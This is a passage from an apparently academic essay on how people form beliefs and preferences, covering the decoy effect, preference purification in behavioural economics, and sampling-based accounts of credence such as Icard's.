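Anna Mahtani's example is harder to answer in that way. You are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower, and your credence is 0.5 that it is Bob and 0.5 that it is the landlord. As Bob is the only tenant you know of, your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then you realise that there may be another tenant. The rule requires you to keep "Bob" and "the landlord" equally likely, and also to keep "a tenant" and "the landlord" equally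 likely. You can do both only if "Bob" and "a tenant" remain equally likely, so your credence that the singer is the other tenant must be zero.

Karni and Vierø could reply that the rule protects only possibilities the agent had already distinguished, and that "a tenant" now covers a new one. That avoids the contradiction, but before you thought of the other tenant, "Bob" and "a tenant" covered exactly the same cases, and you couldn't tell from your old credences which of them the rule was supposed to protect. You have to decide that from what you know about flats and tenants.

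### How people build new theories

Reverse Bayesianism applies only after someone has thought of a new possibility, so it does not explain how people come up with one. Aronowitz points out that the most ideal agents do not face this problem, because they can construct every possible hypothesis and so do not need to be selective about which to construct next. A person has to find a promising theory without going through all the others.

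The psychologist Dedre Gentner thinks that people often do this by analogy, and she and her colleagues studied the writings of the astronomer Johannes Kepler as an example. Kepler wanted to know why the planets farther from the Sun move more slowly. He supposed that the Sun gives out a "motive power" that pushes them round and weakens with distance. To explain how this power could cross empty space without a trace and still act on a planet, he compared it to light, which leaves the Sun, weakens as it spreads, and becomes visible only when it falls on something.

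On Gentner's structure-mapping account, Kepler carried over a set of connected relations from light and left out most of its other features. The source gives something out, which spreads as it travels and so has less effect on distant bodies. He then looked for places where the comparison failed. For instance, an opaque body blocks light, but a planet doesn't stop when another passes in front of the Sun. As Aronowitz describes the theory, the thinker adjusts the comparison as her understanding of both subjects improves.

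Aronowitz observes that the psychology and the theory of rationality support each other here. Evidence that real discoverers often use analogy makes it look like a better rational method of discovery, which in turn makes it more plausible that they use it. This reasoning can mislead, because historians study successful discoverers far more than people whose analogies came to nothing. Kepler's own theory was wrong, since the Sun does not push the planets along their orbits, but it gave him something definite to work on. A method of inventing hypotheses can do that even if it does not often produce true ones.

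Laboratory experiments can test the later stage, in which people improve a theory they already have. In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, Neil Bramley, Peter Dayan, Thomas Griffiths and David Lagnado (2017) gave people systems of three or four components and asked which components affected which others. Participants could switch a component on or hold it off, watch how the others responded, and draw arrows to show the causal links they believed in. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared scientists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, able to replace planks but never to start afresh.

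Even these small systems allow many possible causal diagrams. If causal loops are ruled out, there are 25 for three components, 543 for four and 29,281 for five. An ideal learner would assign a probability to each diagram and update all the probabilities after every test. Bramley and colleagues proposed that people instead keep one diagram and reconsider it one arrow at a time in the light of recent tests. Four components form six pairs, and each pair can have an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow, so the learner has at most twelve single changes to consider at each step.

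Bramley and colleagues analysed three experiments and found support for this model. People's new diagrams depended heavily on their previous ones. This makes learning manageable, but the learner can get stuck if the right theory differs from the current one in several arrows and each change makes the diagram worse until all of them are in place. Two people who see the same evidence in a different order may also end up with different diagrams.

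The experiments used very small systems and a task designed to bring out causal reasoning, so they do not show that people form their political or religious views in this way. But they make it harder to say what a learner believes, because Bramley's learner has one diagram that she tends to alter, instead of the ideal learner's 543 credences about a system of four components. A researcher can still assign her 543 numbers, for instance by estimating how often she would end up with each diagram if she repeated the task many times.

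## The view that stable preferences lie behind noisy choices

The diner who leans towards the Xi'an noodles once Lanzhou noodles are on the menu seems to have no settled preference between noodles and aubergine. But she may have one and be unable to read it clearly. On the structural model, a person has stable preferences, and noise gets between those preferences and her choices. Noise here means variation in her responses to the same problem that no change in the problem explains. (The name has nothing to do with "structural estimation" in economics.)

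Noise alone doesn't explain the diner's choices. If she misjudges dishes at random, she should err in favour of the aubergine as often as the noodles, whatever else is on the menu. In *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) showed how noise could bias choices in one direction, and theirs is the strongest version of the structural model.

### The decoy effect

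The Lanzhou noodles are a decoy, an added option that shifts choices towards a similar but better original option. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated the effect in 1982 with products such as cars, restaurants and beers. Each problem offered two options, for example one with a better price and one with better quality. Two weeks later, 93 participants came back and answered the same problems with a decoy added. Across all the products, the share choosing the option that was better than the decoy rose by nine percentage points.

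People can reasonably disagree about what a beer is worth, so it is hard to say whether these participants chose badly. In 1991 Douglas Wedell instead used gambles, which have an obvious measure of worth in their average payout, or expected value. One of his problems used these gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | $12 | $9.96 |
| B | 0.67 | $15 | $10.05 |
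| Decoy near A | 0.78 | $10 | $7.80 |
| Decoy near B | 0.62 | $13 | $8.06 |

A and B are worth almost the same. The decoy near A is worse than A on both features, but it offers a better chance of winning than B does. Each participant chose between A and B twice, once with each decoy on the list. In about 20% of cases, participants picked A when the decoy was near A and B when it was near B. Someone who always acted on a fixed ranking of A and B would not switch between them in this way.

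Some of this switching could be due to carelessness, so Wedell also counted switches in the opposite direction, and found fewer of them. As a control, he used a decoy with a smaller prize than either A or B. Participants then switched towards the decoy's neighbour no more often than away from it, so adding a bad third option was not enough by itself to produce the imbalance.

Researchers have since reported decoy effects in honeybees, hummingbirds and slime moulds. Many took the effect as proof that people do not choose by assigning each option a value and picking the highest. It appears to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson concluded in 1993 that people "err by complicating rather than by simplifying the task".

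### Two imperfect readings of the same gambles

Howes and colleagues start with an agent who wants the gamble with the highest expected value but can't multiply reliably. She has two kinds of information about the gambles.

She gets some of it by attempting the calculation. For a gamble with chance p and prize v, she arrives at

M = p^α × U(v) + error

Here U(v) is how much she values the prize, and the exponent α allows her to give chances too much or too little weight. The error is a random amount from a bell curve centred on zero. If α is 1 and U(v) is v, M is the true expected value plus noise. She might put A at $9.20 and B at $10.90 on one occasion, and A at $10.60 and B at $9.50 on another.

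She gets the rest by comparing the features of each pair of gambles, noting which has the better chance and which has the bigger prize, or that they are about equal. She sometimes gets these comparisons wrong too, but these mistakes are at least partly independent of her calculation errors. It is also easier to see that $12 is more than $10 than to multiply 12 by 0.83.

She then combines her calculations and comparisons. Many different sets of three gambles could have produced the same results, so she needs the average true expected value of each gamble across all those sets. These averages depend on which gambles she is likely to meet, so Howes and colleagues specified how common different chances and prizes are in her environment. To find the averages, they simulated between one and fifty billion sets of gambles, grouped the sets that produced the same calculations and comparisons, and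 averaged the true expected value of each gamble within each group. The agent chooses the gamble with the highest average.

She prefers the gamble with the higher expected value whether or not the decoy is present. The decoy changes only her evidence about which gamble that is.

### Why a decoy can be evidence

An option that nobody wants can be informative. Suppose you are choosing between two options, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. You can't see the amounts, so each option has an expected worth of 1/2. Now a third option is added, its worth drawn in the same way, and you learn only that it is worth less than one of the original two, the target. Two random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into three parts that are equal on average, so the higher point lies at 2/3 on average. The target's expected worth is now 2/3. You have learned nothing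 about the other original option, so its expected worth is still 1/2, and you should take the target.

Howes and colleagues give a related argument that also works for other ranges of value. If the values of three options, A, B and D, come from the same distribution, their six possible orders are equally likely. B beats D in three of them: B > A > D, B > D > A, and A > B > D. B also beats A in two of those three. So someone who knows only that B is better than D should think there is a 2/3 chance that B is better than A.

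Real gambles are more complicated because the agent compares their features rather than their total worth. Wedell's decoy near A is worse than A on both features, but compared with B it has a better chance of winning and a smaller prize. The agent therefore knows that A is better than at least one option, but doesn't know whether B is. In one simulated environment, the gamble with the bigger prize was a slightly better bet when there were only two options, but the gamble with the better chance became the better bet once a decoy slightly worse than it was added.

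An agent who calculates perfectly gains nothing from comparing A with the decoy. She already knows that A is worth $9.96, so learning that it beats the decoy doesn't change her estimate. The model therefore produces no reversals when calculation noise is zero, and more of them as the noise increases. More mistakes in comparing features lead to fewer reversals, because they make the decoy less reliable as evidence. In the simulations, an agent who used both calculations and comparisons did better than one who used calculations alone. Howes and colleagues conclude that a person who never reversed her choices would earn less than she could.

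That conclusion depends on how the decoy got onto the menu. Suppose a shop stocks a worse version of the television it wants to sell. It could do this whether the television was good or bad, so the worse version is no evidence of quality. In the toy case, if someone always adds a rival that is worse than the target, the chance that the target beats the other original option stays at 1/2. Howes and colleagues compare their argument to the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a door with no prize behind it and the contestant has to decide whether to switch to another door. The right answer there also depends on how the host chose the door. Wedell placed his decoys deliberately, so at best his participants were applying a generally useful rule in a case where it could not help them identify the better option.

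The predicted effect also depends on the agent's environment, and it rapidly disappears if bigger prizes nearly always come with smaller chances of winning (a correlation stronger than about −0.9).

### How well the model fits

Howes and colleagues adjusted three numbers to match Wedell's results. The best fit had a calculation noise of 0.35, a 0.1 probability of error in each comparison, and an α of 1.5. The model's predictions were then off by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and it correctly predicted that the control decoy would have no effect. An α of 1.5 makes the calculation favour gambles that are likely to pay, which Wedell's participants preferred overall. Before any noise is added, A comes out at 0.83^1.5 × 12 = 9.07 and B at 0.67^1.5 × 15 = 8.23.

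A model with three adjustable numbers can match a small set of results fairly easily, so Howes and colleagues also tried a harder test. They fitted the model only to the switches away from the decoy's neighbour, then used it to predict the switches towards that neighbour. The model predicted reversals for the right decoys, but more reversals than Wedell had found.

The same assumptions explain two other effects of adding an option. People often move towards a middle option when someone adds an extreme one, and a near-copy of an option takes more choices from the option it copies than from the others. The model's account of time pressure is less convincing. Jonathan Pettibone gave people two, four, six or eight seconds to look at three options and found that the decoy effect was weaker when they had less time. To reproduce this, Howes and colleagues assumed that hurrying causes more mistakes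 in comparing features but doesn't change the noise in people's calculations. If hurrying mainly made the calculations noisier, the model would predict a stronger decoy effect under time pressure.

Phantom decoys are a more serious difficulty. A phantom decoy is better than one of the other options, the target, but nobody can choose it. On the model, people who see that the target is worse than something should think less of it and choose it less often. Three sets of experiments give conflicting answers:

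- Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer showed people three gambles for eight seconds, removed one, and gave them two seconds to choose. As the model predicts, people chose the target less often.
- Pettibone and Wedell used consumer goods, such as computers that differed in memory and speed. In their first experiment, people chose the target *more* often in four of the five versions tested. In the second, they did so in two of the five.
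- Daniele Scarpi and Gabriele Pizzi found that the target gained when people knew from the start that the decoy was unavailable, and lost when they found out only after trying to choose it.

Howes and colleagues admit that their model has no straightforward way to distinguish between the cases that Scarpi and Pizzi compared. They point out that 27 of the 262 people in Pettibone and Wedell's second experiment behaved as the model predicts. But 79 consistently did the opposite, and the remaining 156 showed no clear effect. Pettibone and Wedell had sorted people into these groups by the size and direction of the effect they showed, so some group was likely to fit the model.

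### When one option is clearly better

In Wedell's problems, a participant who switched between A and B lost at most a few cents in expected value, so the reversals couldn't show that decoys lead people to choose badly. In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017), including Howes, varied the difference in expected value between the two main gambles. In their first experiment, volunteers read each gamble's chance and prize from grids of coloured squares. The decoy shifted choices when the expected values were equal or differed by three points, but had no reliable effect when they differed by six or nine.

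In another experiment, Farmer and colleagues described the gambles in words, with one worth 0%, 20%, 100% or 300% more than the other. The effect shrank as the gap grew and had disappeared at 300%. At 100%, it appeared only after they excluded participants who had often chosen the decoy.

People will give up some expected value because of a decoy. Farmer and colleagues argue that this is compatible with good reasoning under noise. If one gamble is worth four times as much as the other, even a rough calculation will show which is better, and the decoy adds little. When the gap is small, a rule that helps on average will sometimes lead people to pick the worse gamble. This is a fair defence, but the results don't favour the noisy-calculation model over its rivals, because a large enough gap would also outweigh a small, irrational boost that a decoy gave to the gamble it resembles.

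### Numbers, wheels and diluted grape drink

A model of how people choose should work outside the laboratory, but the decoy effect may not occur there. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies. Five described every feature with plain numbers, and four of those found the effect. In 27 others, people could taste, touch or see at least one of the features, and none of these produced a significant decoy effect. In one, people tried cherry Kool-Aid, grape Kool-Aid and grape Kool-Aid at half strength. Adding the half-strength drink should have made the normal grape more popular, but the normal grape's share fell from 53% to 39%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

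Frederick and colleagues also presented the same options in different ways. The gambles in the table were a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33 (the target), with a 28% chance of $30 as the decoy. Half of the participants saw a shaded wheel instead of the percentage. The televisions differed in price and picture quality, and people saw the quality as either a rating or a sample image.

| Options | Format | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
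|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Numbers | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles | Wheels | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Numbers | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Images | 53% | 35% |

A larger study of the televisions, with about 4,000 people, again found an effect with numbers but not with images. It did not replicate the drop in the last row.

The structural model can explain the Kool-Aid result. Someone who has just tasted both flavours knows which one she likes, so her choices contain little noise and the model predicts few reversals. The result with the wheels is harder to explain. Participants could see that two of the wheels were the same and that $30 is less than $33, and almost nobody chose the decoy, so they had evidently made the comparison. Expected values should also be harder to work out from a shaded wheel than from a percentage, which would add noise. With more noise and an equally easy comparison,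 the decoy effect should be stronger, but Frederick and colleagues found none.

Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replied that the effect often fails to appear when other considerations matter more to people, or when they are unlikely to notice that one option beats another. He maintained that well-designed studies often find it, especially when price is one of the features. His explanation may well account for the jelly beans and film sequels that Frederick and colleagues also tried, but not for the wheels. Farmer and colleagues did find the effect with their coloured squares, which people had to read without numerals. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) reports that, overall, the effect is large when people see numbers or graphs of numbers, and very rare when they see real objects or pictures of them. The decoy effect is probably real,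 but it occurs in a much narrower range of settings than its fame suggests, and the noisy-calculation model doesn't explain its limits.

### Whose ranking counts

Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, repeated Wedell's experiment with 150 students and again found reversals in about 20% of pairs. When the decoy was worse than its neighbour on one feature, 66% of students' switches between A and B went towards the neighbour. For decoys that were worse on both features, like those in the table of Wedell's gambles, the figure was 57%, which could have been due to chance.

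Hao and Lewis (Lewis is a co-author of the noisy-calculation model) also found that students who reversed more often chose gambles with a higher expected value on average. They take this as evidence that reversing is part of a good strategy. But all of Wedell's main gambles have an expected value of about $10, so almost the only way to do badly is to choose a decoy. A student who chose a decoy also could not show a reversal on that pair. Careful students would therefore have had both more reversals and higher expected values, even if reversing did not help them.

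Their other experiments, which used ethical dilemmas, show why a decoy may work on one person and not on another. In one dilemma, a sheriff has to release a prisoner from an overcrowded jail. One man robbed a child to help his own sick child, another robbed a child to help his sick parent, and a third robbed a middle-aged person to help a friend's sick pet. Most people find it more excusable to steal for a sick child than for a sick parent, so the man with the sick parent was meant to be the decoy. But for anyone who ranks the parent first, the man with the sick child is the decoy.

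Reversals were common in some dilemmas and rare or absent in others. Hao and Lewis simulated 500 participants using rankings that 57 people had given in a separate study. Differences in ranking accounted for part of the variation between dilemmas. This suggests that people bring fairly definite rankings to the task, as the structural model requires. However, the simulation takes those rankings as given and doesn't test whether noise causes the reversals.

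### The inner rational agent

Howes and colleagues had to specify what their agent wants, and they chose expected money. That is reasonable for gambles, but a researcher cannot calculate the expected value of a beer or a prisoner. Many behavioural economists nevertheless assume that people have stable preferences in such cases too, and that psychological quirks distort them. These economists try to work out what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly, and judge policies by how well they satisfy those corrected preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman named this procedure preference purification.

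Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this view treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists explain the shell's errors in detail, but never how the agent inside reasons. In one well-known experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and were deciding whether to sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. Correct reasoning may not lead to any one price, in which case there is no true valuation to recover.

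In *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, Sugden (2015) searches psychology for the missing explanation. He considers an experiment in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something like a Mars bar over an apple if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry. Hungry people pay more attention to how filling a snack is. To say what the workers *really* preferred, an economist would have to know how much attention they ought to pay to each feature. The economist can't settle this by assuming equal attention to every feature, because nobody can say how many features there are. A snack's effect on your weight might be part of its effect on your health, or might count separately.

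Sugden also examines a model by the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, which does include true preferences. A shopper rates a French wine 9 out of 10 and an Austrian wine 6. In a supermarket they cost $20 and $10. The French wine is 1.5 times as good but twice as expensive, so the price stands out and she leans towards the Austrian. In a restaurant they cost $50 and $40. The French wine is now only 1.25 times as expensive, so the quality stands out and she leans towards the French. Bordalo and colleagues call these leanings distortions of her rational preference. Sugden points out that price and quality would stand out in the same way whichever wine she rationally preferred, so the rational preference does not help explain the switch.

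Sugden's other example is a woman deciding whether to buy or rent a house. Her attention moves back and forth between the possibility that prices will rise and the possibility that they will fall. If she deliberated for a long time, she would spend 60% of that time thinking about a rise. On a standard psychological model, this makes her likely to choose as if the probability of a rise were 0.6. But Sugden sees no reason why the time she spends thinking about a rise should determine which choice is correct for her.

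These arguments count more against preference purification than against the noisy-calculation model. The agent that Howes and colleagues describe wants a higher expected value, which explains why she considers the decoy at all. If she wanted only the biggest prize, she could identify it without the decoy. She also has no faulty shell, since the same process produces both her preference reversals and her good decisions.

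However, the model shows only that stable preferences *could* lie behind reversals, because it assumes them from the start. A theory can use the same kind of statistical reasoning without that assumption. In *A Bayesian model of context-sensitive value attribution*, the value of a reward depends on how it compares with what the person expected in that setting, so £3 can feel like a loss to someone who expected £3.50. That theory covers expectations that people form before they see their options, so it isn't a direct rival on decoys. But it shows that someone can reason well about uncertain rewards without giving each one the same value in every setting.

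### Hausman's reply

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) identifies three criticisms that Infante and colleagues make of behavioural economists, and he questions all three. The criticisms are that psychology gives no basis for attributing purified preferences to people, that there is little evidence about what those preferences are, and that policies should help people to choose instead of satisfying preferences they may not have. Hausman also distinguishes his own account of welfare from the views of these economists.

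These criticisms are worth separating because one can succeed where another fails. Some households buy their electricity on a needlessly expensive tariff because the price plans are complicated. Psychologists may be able to explain the mistake without mentioning any hidden preference, but there is still excellent evidence that these households would rather pay less for the same electricity. Infante and colleagues accept this case, but they think it works because tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, and they see no similar ranking for mugs or snacks. Wedell's gambles are closer to the tariffs, which is one reason the structural model looks better for the gambles than for beer.

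In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered that Hausman's defence still relies on an inner rational agent. The dispute has been hard to settle partly because the term "purified preferences" is vague. According to *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022), behavioural economists agree that these are in some way a corrected version of people's actual preferences, but have reached no explicit consensus beyond that.

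### Correcting people's choices

The dispute matters for policy because governments and firms already try to steer people away from supposed mistakes. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's standard example is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front, and Sunstein and Thaler advise her to use the display to nudge customers towards choices that make them better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the customer would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

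If Infante and colleagues are right, this test often has no answer. A customer who takes whichever of the cake or fruit is at the front may have no further preference for the director to discover. The director can still put the fruit first because it is healthier, but then she is relying on her own judgement about what is good for her customers rather than theirs.

Someone who accepts purified preferences need not support nudging. Hausman endorses them as a way to measure welfare but, as Infante and colleagues note, has serious reservations about nudging as a policy.

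If the noisy-calculation model is right that people reverse their choices because they can't calculate well, a regulator could instead do the calculation for them, for example by requiring every electricity supplier to state what a typical household would pay in a year. With less noise, decoys should have less influence. The regulator would have no reason to remove every inferior option, since on this model those present by chance help people choose. It could reasonably object to decoys planted by sellers, but if Frederick and colleagues are right about how rarely decoys work on real products, a rule against planting them would achieve little.

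Sugden thinks policymakers should stop looking for true preferences and instead value people's opportunities, respecting whatever preferences they act on, coherent or not. The cafeteria director would then make sure that customers can get both fruit and cake, without asking which they really want. But this approach offers no obvious objection to planting a decoy, since that adds an option without removing any.

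## The view that beliefs and preferences are dispositions to sample

If Sugden's house buyer deliberated for long enough, she would spend 60% of her time imagining a rise in prices. On the structural model, what she imagines is a noisy reading of a credence she already has, whereas on the dispositional model, her credence is the tendency to imagine a rise 60% of the time, with no separate credence underlying it.

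Icard makes the fullest case for this view. Ramsey tied a person's degree of belief to how far she is prepared to act on it, while Icard ties it to what goes on in her head. People have mental models of the world that can produce imagined cases. A person's credence in rain is roughly the proportion of rainy cases her model would produce if it ran repeatedly. Icard counts the model's tendency to produce rainy cases as a credence because it reflects how likely rain looks to her, responds to evidence, and combines with what she wants to guide her actions.

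Icard applies the view to quick, intuitive judgements, such as whether to risk walking home under a grey sky. It does not cover a doctor who looks up statistics and applies Bayes' rule on paper.

### Judging by a few cases

To sample is to draw cases at random and judge from them. If the walker recalls ten mornings like this one and it rained on six of them, she can estimate the chance of rain at 0.6. An estimate from ten draws will typically be off by about 0.15, and one from a thousand draws by about 0.015.

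She can also choose without estimating any probability. She imagines a few days, adds up the utility each act would have brought her, and picks the act with the higher total. If she imagines one wet day and two dry ones, taking the umbrella scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 and leaving it scores 0 + 10 + 10 = 20, so she leaves it. If two of the three days are wet, taking it scores 15 and leaving it scores 10, so she takes it. The more days she imagines, the closer she comes to maximising expected utility.

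Her mind need not store the number 0.6 to produce rain 60% of the time. Icard shows this with a device built by the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. In a Galton box, balls fall through rows of evenly spaced pegs and collect in slots at the bottom. Suppose there are four rows and each peg sends the ball left or right with equal probability. There are then 2⁴ = 16 equally likely paths. Six lead to the middle slot, four to each slot beside it, and one to each slot at the edge. A ball therefore lands in the middle 37.5% of the time and at the left edge 6.25% of the time. With more rows, the pile of balls approaches a bell curve. Each ball is a sample from a probability distribution, though no part of the box stores the probabilities.

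### A network that imagines rooms

Harman objected that a mind can't hold all the credences that Bayes' rule requires. Icard answers with a small network for guessing whether a room contains a chair, a lamp, a window, a sink or a stove. The network stores none of the 80 conditional probabilities for those five objects.

The network has one on/off unit for each object. A connection joins each pair of units, with a positive strength if the objects tend to occur together and a negative strength if they don't. To run the network, you pick a unit at random, add up the strengths of its connections to the units that are on, and switch it on with probability

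1 / (1 + e^(−total))

At each step, you switch a unit, such as the stove, on or off. The probability of switching it on depends on the total strength of its connections to the units that are already on. The connection between sink and stove has a strength of 1.1, so if only the sink is on, the stove comes on with probability 0.75. The connection between chair and stove has a strength of −1.1, so if the chair is on too, the total is zero and the probability falls to 0.5. After many such steps, the units that are on make up one imagined room. To find out about rooms with a window and a lamp, you keep those two units on throughout. A chair then appears in 81% of rooms, compared with 24% if you keep the stove and the sink on instead.

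Ten connection strengths therefore fix all 80 probabilities, and a network for forty objects would need only 780 strengths. But this kind of network represents only how objects go together in pairs. In Icard's example, sinks and chairs seldom share a room, but they might in rooms with a minibar, and representing that would take a more complicated model.

Computer scientists call this network a Boltzmann machine. Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater used it in their 2016 paper *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities*, where they argued that the brain can approximate Bayesian reasoning by sampling even if it never represents a probability. Such a network can also learn its connection strengths from experience, as they explain in *The sampling brain* (2017). They concede that the Boltzmann machine doesn't work well at larger sizes, though later sampling methods do better.

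### Why a short run depends on where it starts

The room network uses a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample by moving randomly from one possibility to the next. "Markov" means that each step depends only on the current possibility.

Suppose someone is trying to guess a percentage. She has a current guess and considers another one nearby. If the new guess is more plausible, she moves to it. If it is half as plausible, she moves to it half of the time. Over a long run, the share of her time she spends at each guess comes to match its probability. For example, suppose the only possible guesses are 30 and 35, and 30 is twice as plausible. She always moves from 35 to 30, but she moves from 30 to 35 only half of the time. Over a long run, she must make as many moves in one direction as in the other, so she must spend twice as long at 30.

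Some sampling algorithms need only local knowledge of the distribution, so an agent who uses one never has to add up the plausibility of every possible guess, which is often the part of applying Bayes' rule that takes the most computation. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* gives this as a reason to expect such algorithms in the mind.

The drawback is that a short run stays near its starting point. If she moves by at most five points at a time and takes three steps, she can't get above 25 from a start of 10, or below 50 from a start of 65. With enough steps, the starting point stops affecting where she ends up.

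People's estimates show a similar pattern. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of numbers and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than the number that came up, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen a 10 and 45 among people who had seen a 65. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. Icard reports that Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Noah Goodman could reproduce much of the data on it with a Markov chain that starts from the anchor and stops early.

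### Imprecise feelings and incoherent answers

Many philosophers find it absurd to say that someone's credence is 0.81 and not 0.81001, since nobody feels an opinion that exact and no experimenter could measure one. Icard replies that many physical tendencies are just as exact and just as hard to measure. A slightly bent coin has some exact chance of landing heads, though it would take over a billion tosses to tell 0.81 from 0.81001. People also have no reason to be aware of their own sampling tendencies, so it is unsurprising that their opinions feel vague.

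Icard attributes incoherent judgments, which look more damaging to his view, to how people use a mental model. On his view, the tendencies of a single model can't be incoherent, any more than a Galton box can drop more balls into the left-hand slot than into the left half of the box. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge "A and B" more likely than A alone, which the axioms of probability forbid. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.3 and "A and B" a probability of 0.2. Someone who draws five cases from the model to judge A, and a fresh five to judge "A and B", will rate the conjunction higher about 23% of the time.

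Chance alone can't explain why people make the mistake so systematically, since these draws favour the correct order more often than the wrong one. Icard suggests that people may also draw the two sets of cases in different ways. Tversky and Kahneman found that people thought English words were more likely to end in "-ing" than to have "n" as their second-last letter, although every "-ing" word has an "n" there. Words ending in "-ing" are easier to recall. If people search memory separately for each type of word and don't notice that one type includes the other, they will get the order wrong. Icard calls this explanation a just-so story as it stands, and it needs a separate theory of how memory supplies the words.

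Sanborn and Chater trace such errors to samplers that get stuck. Likely possibilities often come in clusters with unlikely ones in between, and a sampler that moves in small steps may explore one cluster and never reach the others. This could also explain why, according to *The samplr package*, people give an event a lower probability when the question mentions unlikely examples of it than when it mentions likely ones. The examples may determine which cluster the sampling starts in.

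Chater, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain*, hope that sampling will be a single explanation for many classic errors of judgement, and *The Bayesian Sampler* applies the idea to numerical estimates of probability. But other approximations also lead to such errors. Sanborn and Chater point to a rival theory, from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which the brain replaces a complicated distribution with a simpler one, often a single bell curve. A bell curve has only one peak, so it too may miss the other clusters. The errors are therefore much weaker evidence that people sample than that they approximate in some way.

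### Probability matching

Suppose a lamp flashes red on 70% of trials and blue on the rest, in random order, and you have to guess the color of each flash. Your best policy is to guess red every time, which makes you right 70% of the time. In many such experiments, people instead guess red on about 70% of trials. This is called probability matching, and it looks like a mistake.

Sampling explains probability matching simply. Suppose a light flashes red 70% of the time and blue 30%. If a person imagines one flash and guesses that colour, she will guess red 70% of the time, and her guess will be correct 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If she imagines three flashes and guesses the majority colour, she will guess red with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%.

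| Flashes imagined | Guesses red | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tosses a coin) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 63.5% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 66.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 70% |

Psychologists have often described the same behaviour with the softmax rule, a formula that makes better options more likely to be chosen, but not certain. Icard objects that a brain following the formula literally would have to calculate the probabilities perfectly and only then choose at random. He also distinguishes the two explanations with a choice between 99p for certain, £2 if a fair coin lands heads, and £2 if it lands tails. However many tosses someone imagines, at least half will land the same way, so one of the two bets will average at least £1 in her sample. If she chooses by sampling, she will therefore never take the 99p, whereas on one standard setting of the softmax rule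 she would take it about a third of the time.

Group results can mislead, because if 70% of guesses in an experiment are red, each person may be guessing red at random 70% of the time, or seven people in ten may always guess red. Asking the same person twice gives better evidence. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to estimate quantities such as the African share of UN membership, then asked them again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart than when they were made on the same day. One would expect this if each guess were a separate draw from a sensible distribution, with the draws becoming more independent as the person forgets the earlier answer.

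*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes further evidence from a task in which people learned to sort objects into two categories. On average, participants sorted new objects as an ideal Bayesian would, weighting every possible rule by its probability. But the individual answers of more than 100 participants to seven test objects suggested that each person had adopted one or a few rules and stuck to them. More people adopted the more probable rules, so the average answers looked Bayesian even though each person's did not.

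In a similar case, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes, and the median answers were close to ideal. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed that a simple rule of thumb could produce such results even if each person knew only a few examples. They argued that if two samples per person are enough to explain the data, the account is different in kind from a Bayesian one.

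This objection has less force against Icard than against someone who thinks people reason as ideal Bayesians. On the dispositional model, a person's credence lies in what she would draw over many occasions, even if she draws only twice today. But if she remembers only two cakes and would recall the same two every time, her credences are much cruder than the group's answers suggest. Group medians are consistent with both possibilities.

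### How much thinking is worth the time

Vul and colleagues also argue that someone might stop after one or two samples because further samples add little accuracy and take time that could go to another decision.

The seventeenth-century mathematician Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it would take more than 25,000 draws to be "morally certain" of a probability. But a person choosing between two options only needs to know which is more likely. If she meets every probability from 0 to 1 equally often, she will be right 67% of the time with one sample per choice, 70% with three samples, and 75% if she knows the exact probabilities.

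Suppose each right answer wins her $1 and each wrong one costs her $1. Acting on a decision takes five seconds, and drawing a sample takes one. With one sample per decision, she makes 600 decisions in an hour, gets 400 right and wins $200. With three samples, she makes 450 decisions, gets 315 right and wins $180. With about a hundred, she makes about 34 decisions and wins about $17. Vul and colleagues find that, at these stakes, one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample.

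If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing without thinking can be the best strategy. Someone who has 100 seconds, and needs one second to act and another to draw a sample, can make 100 random guesses and expect to win $50. If she draws one sample before each decision, she can make only 50 decisions and would have to get every one right to win as much.

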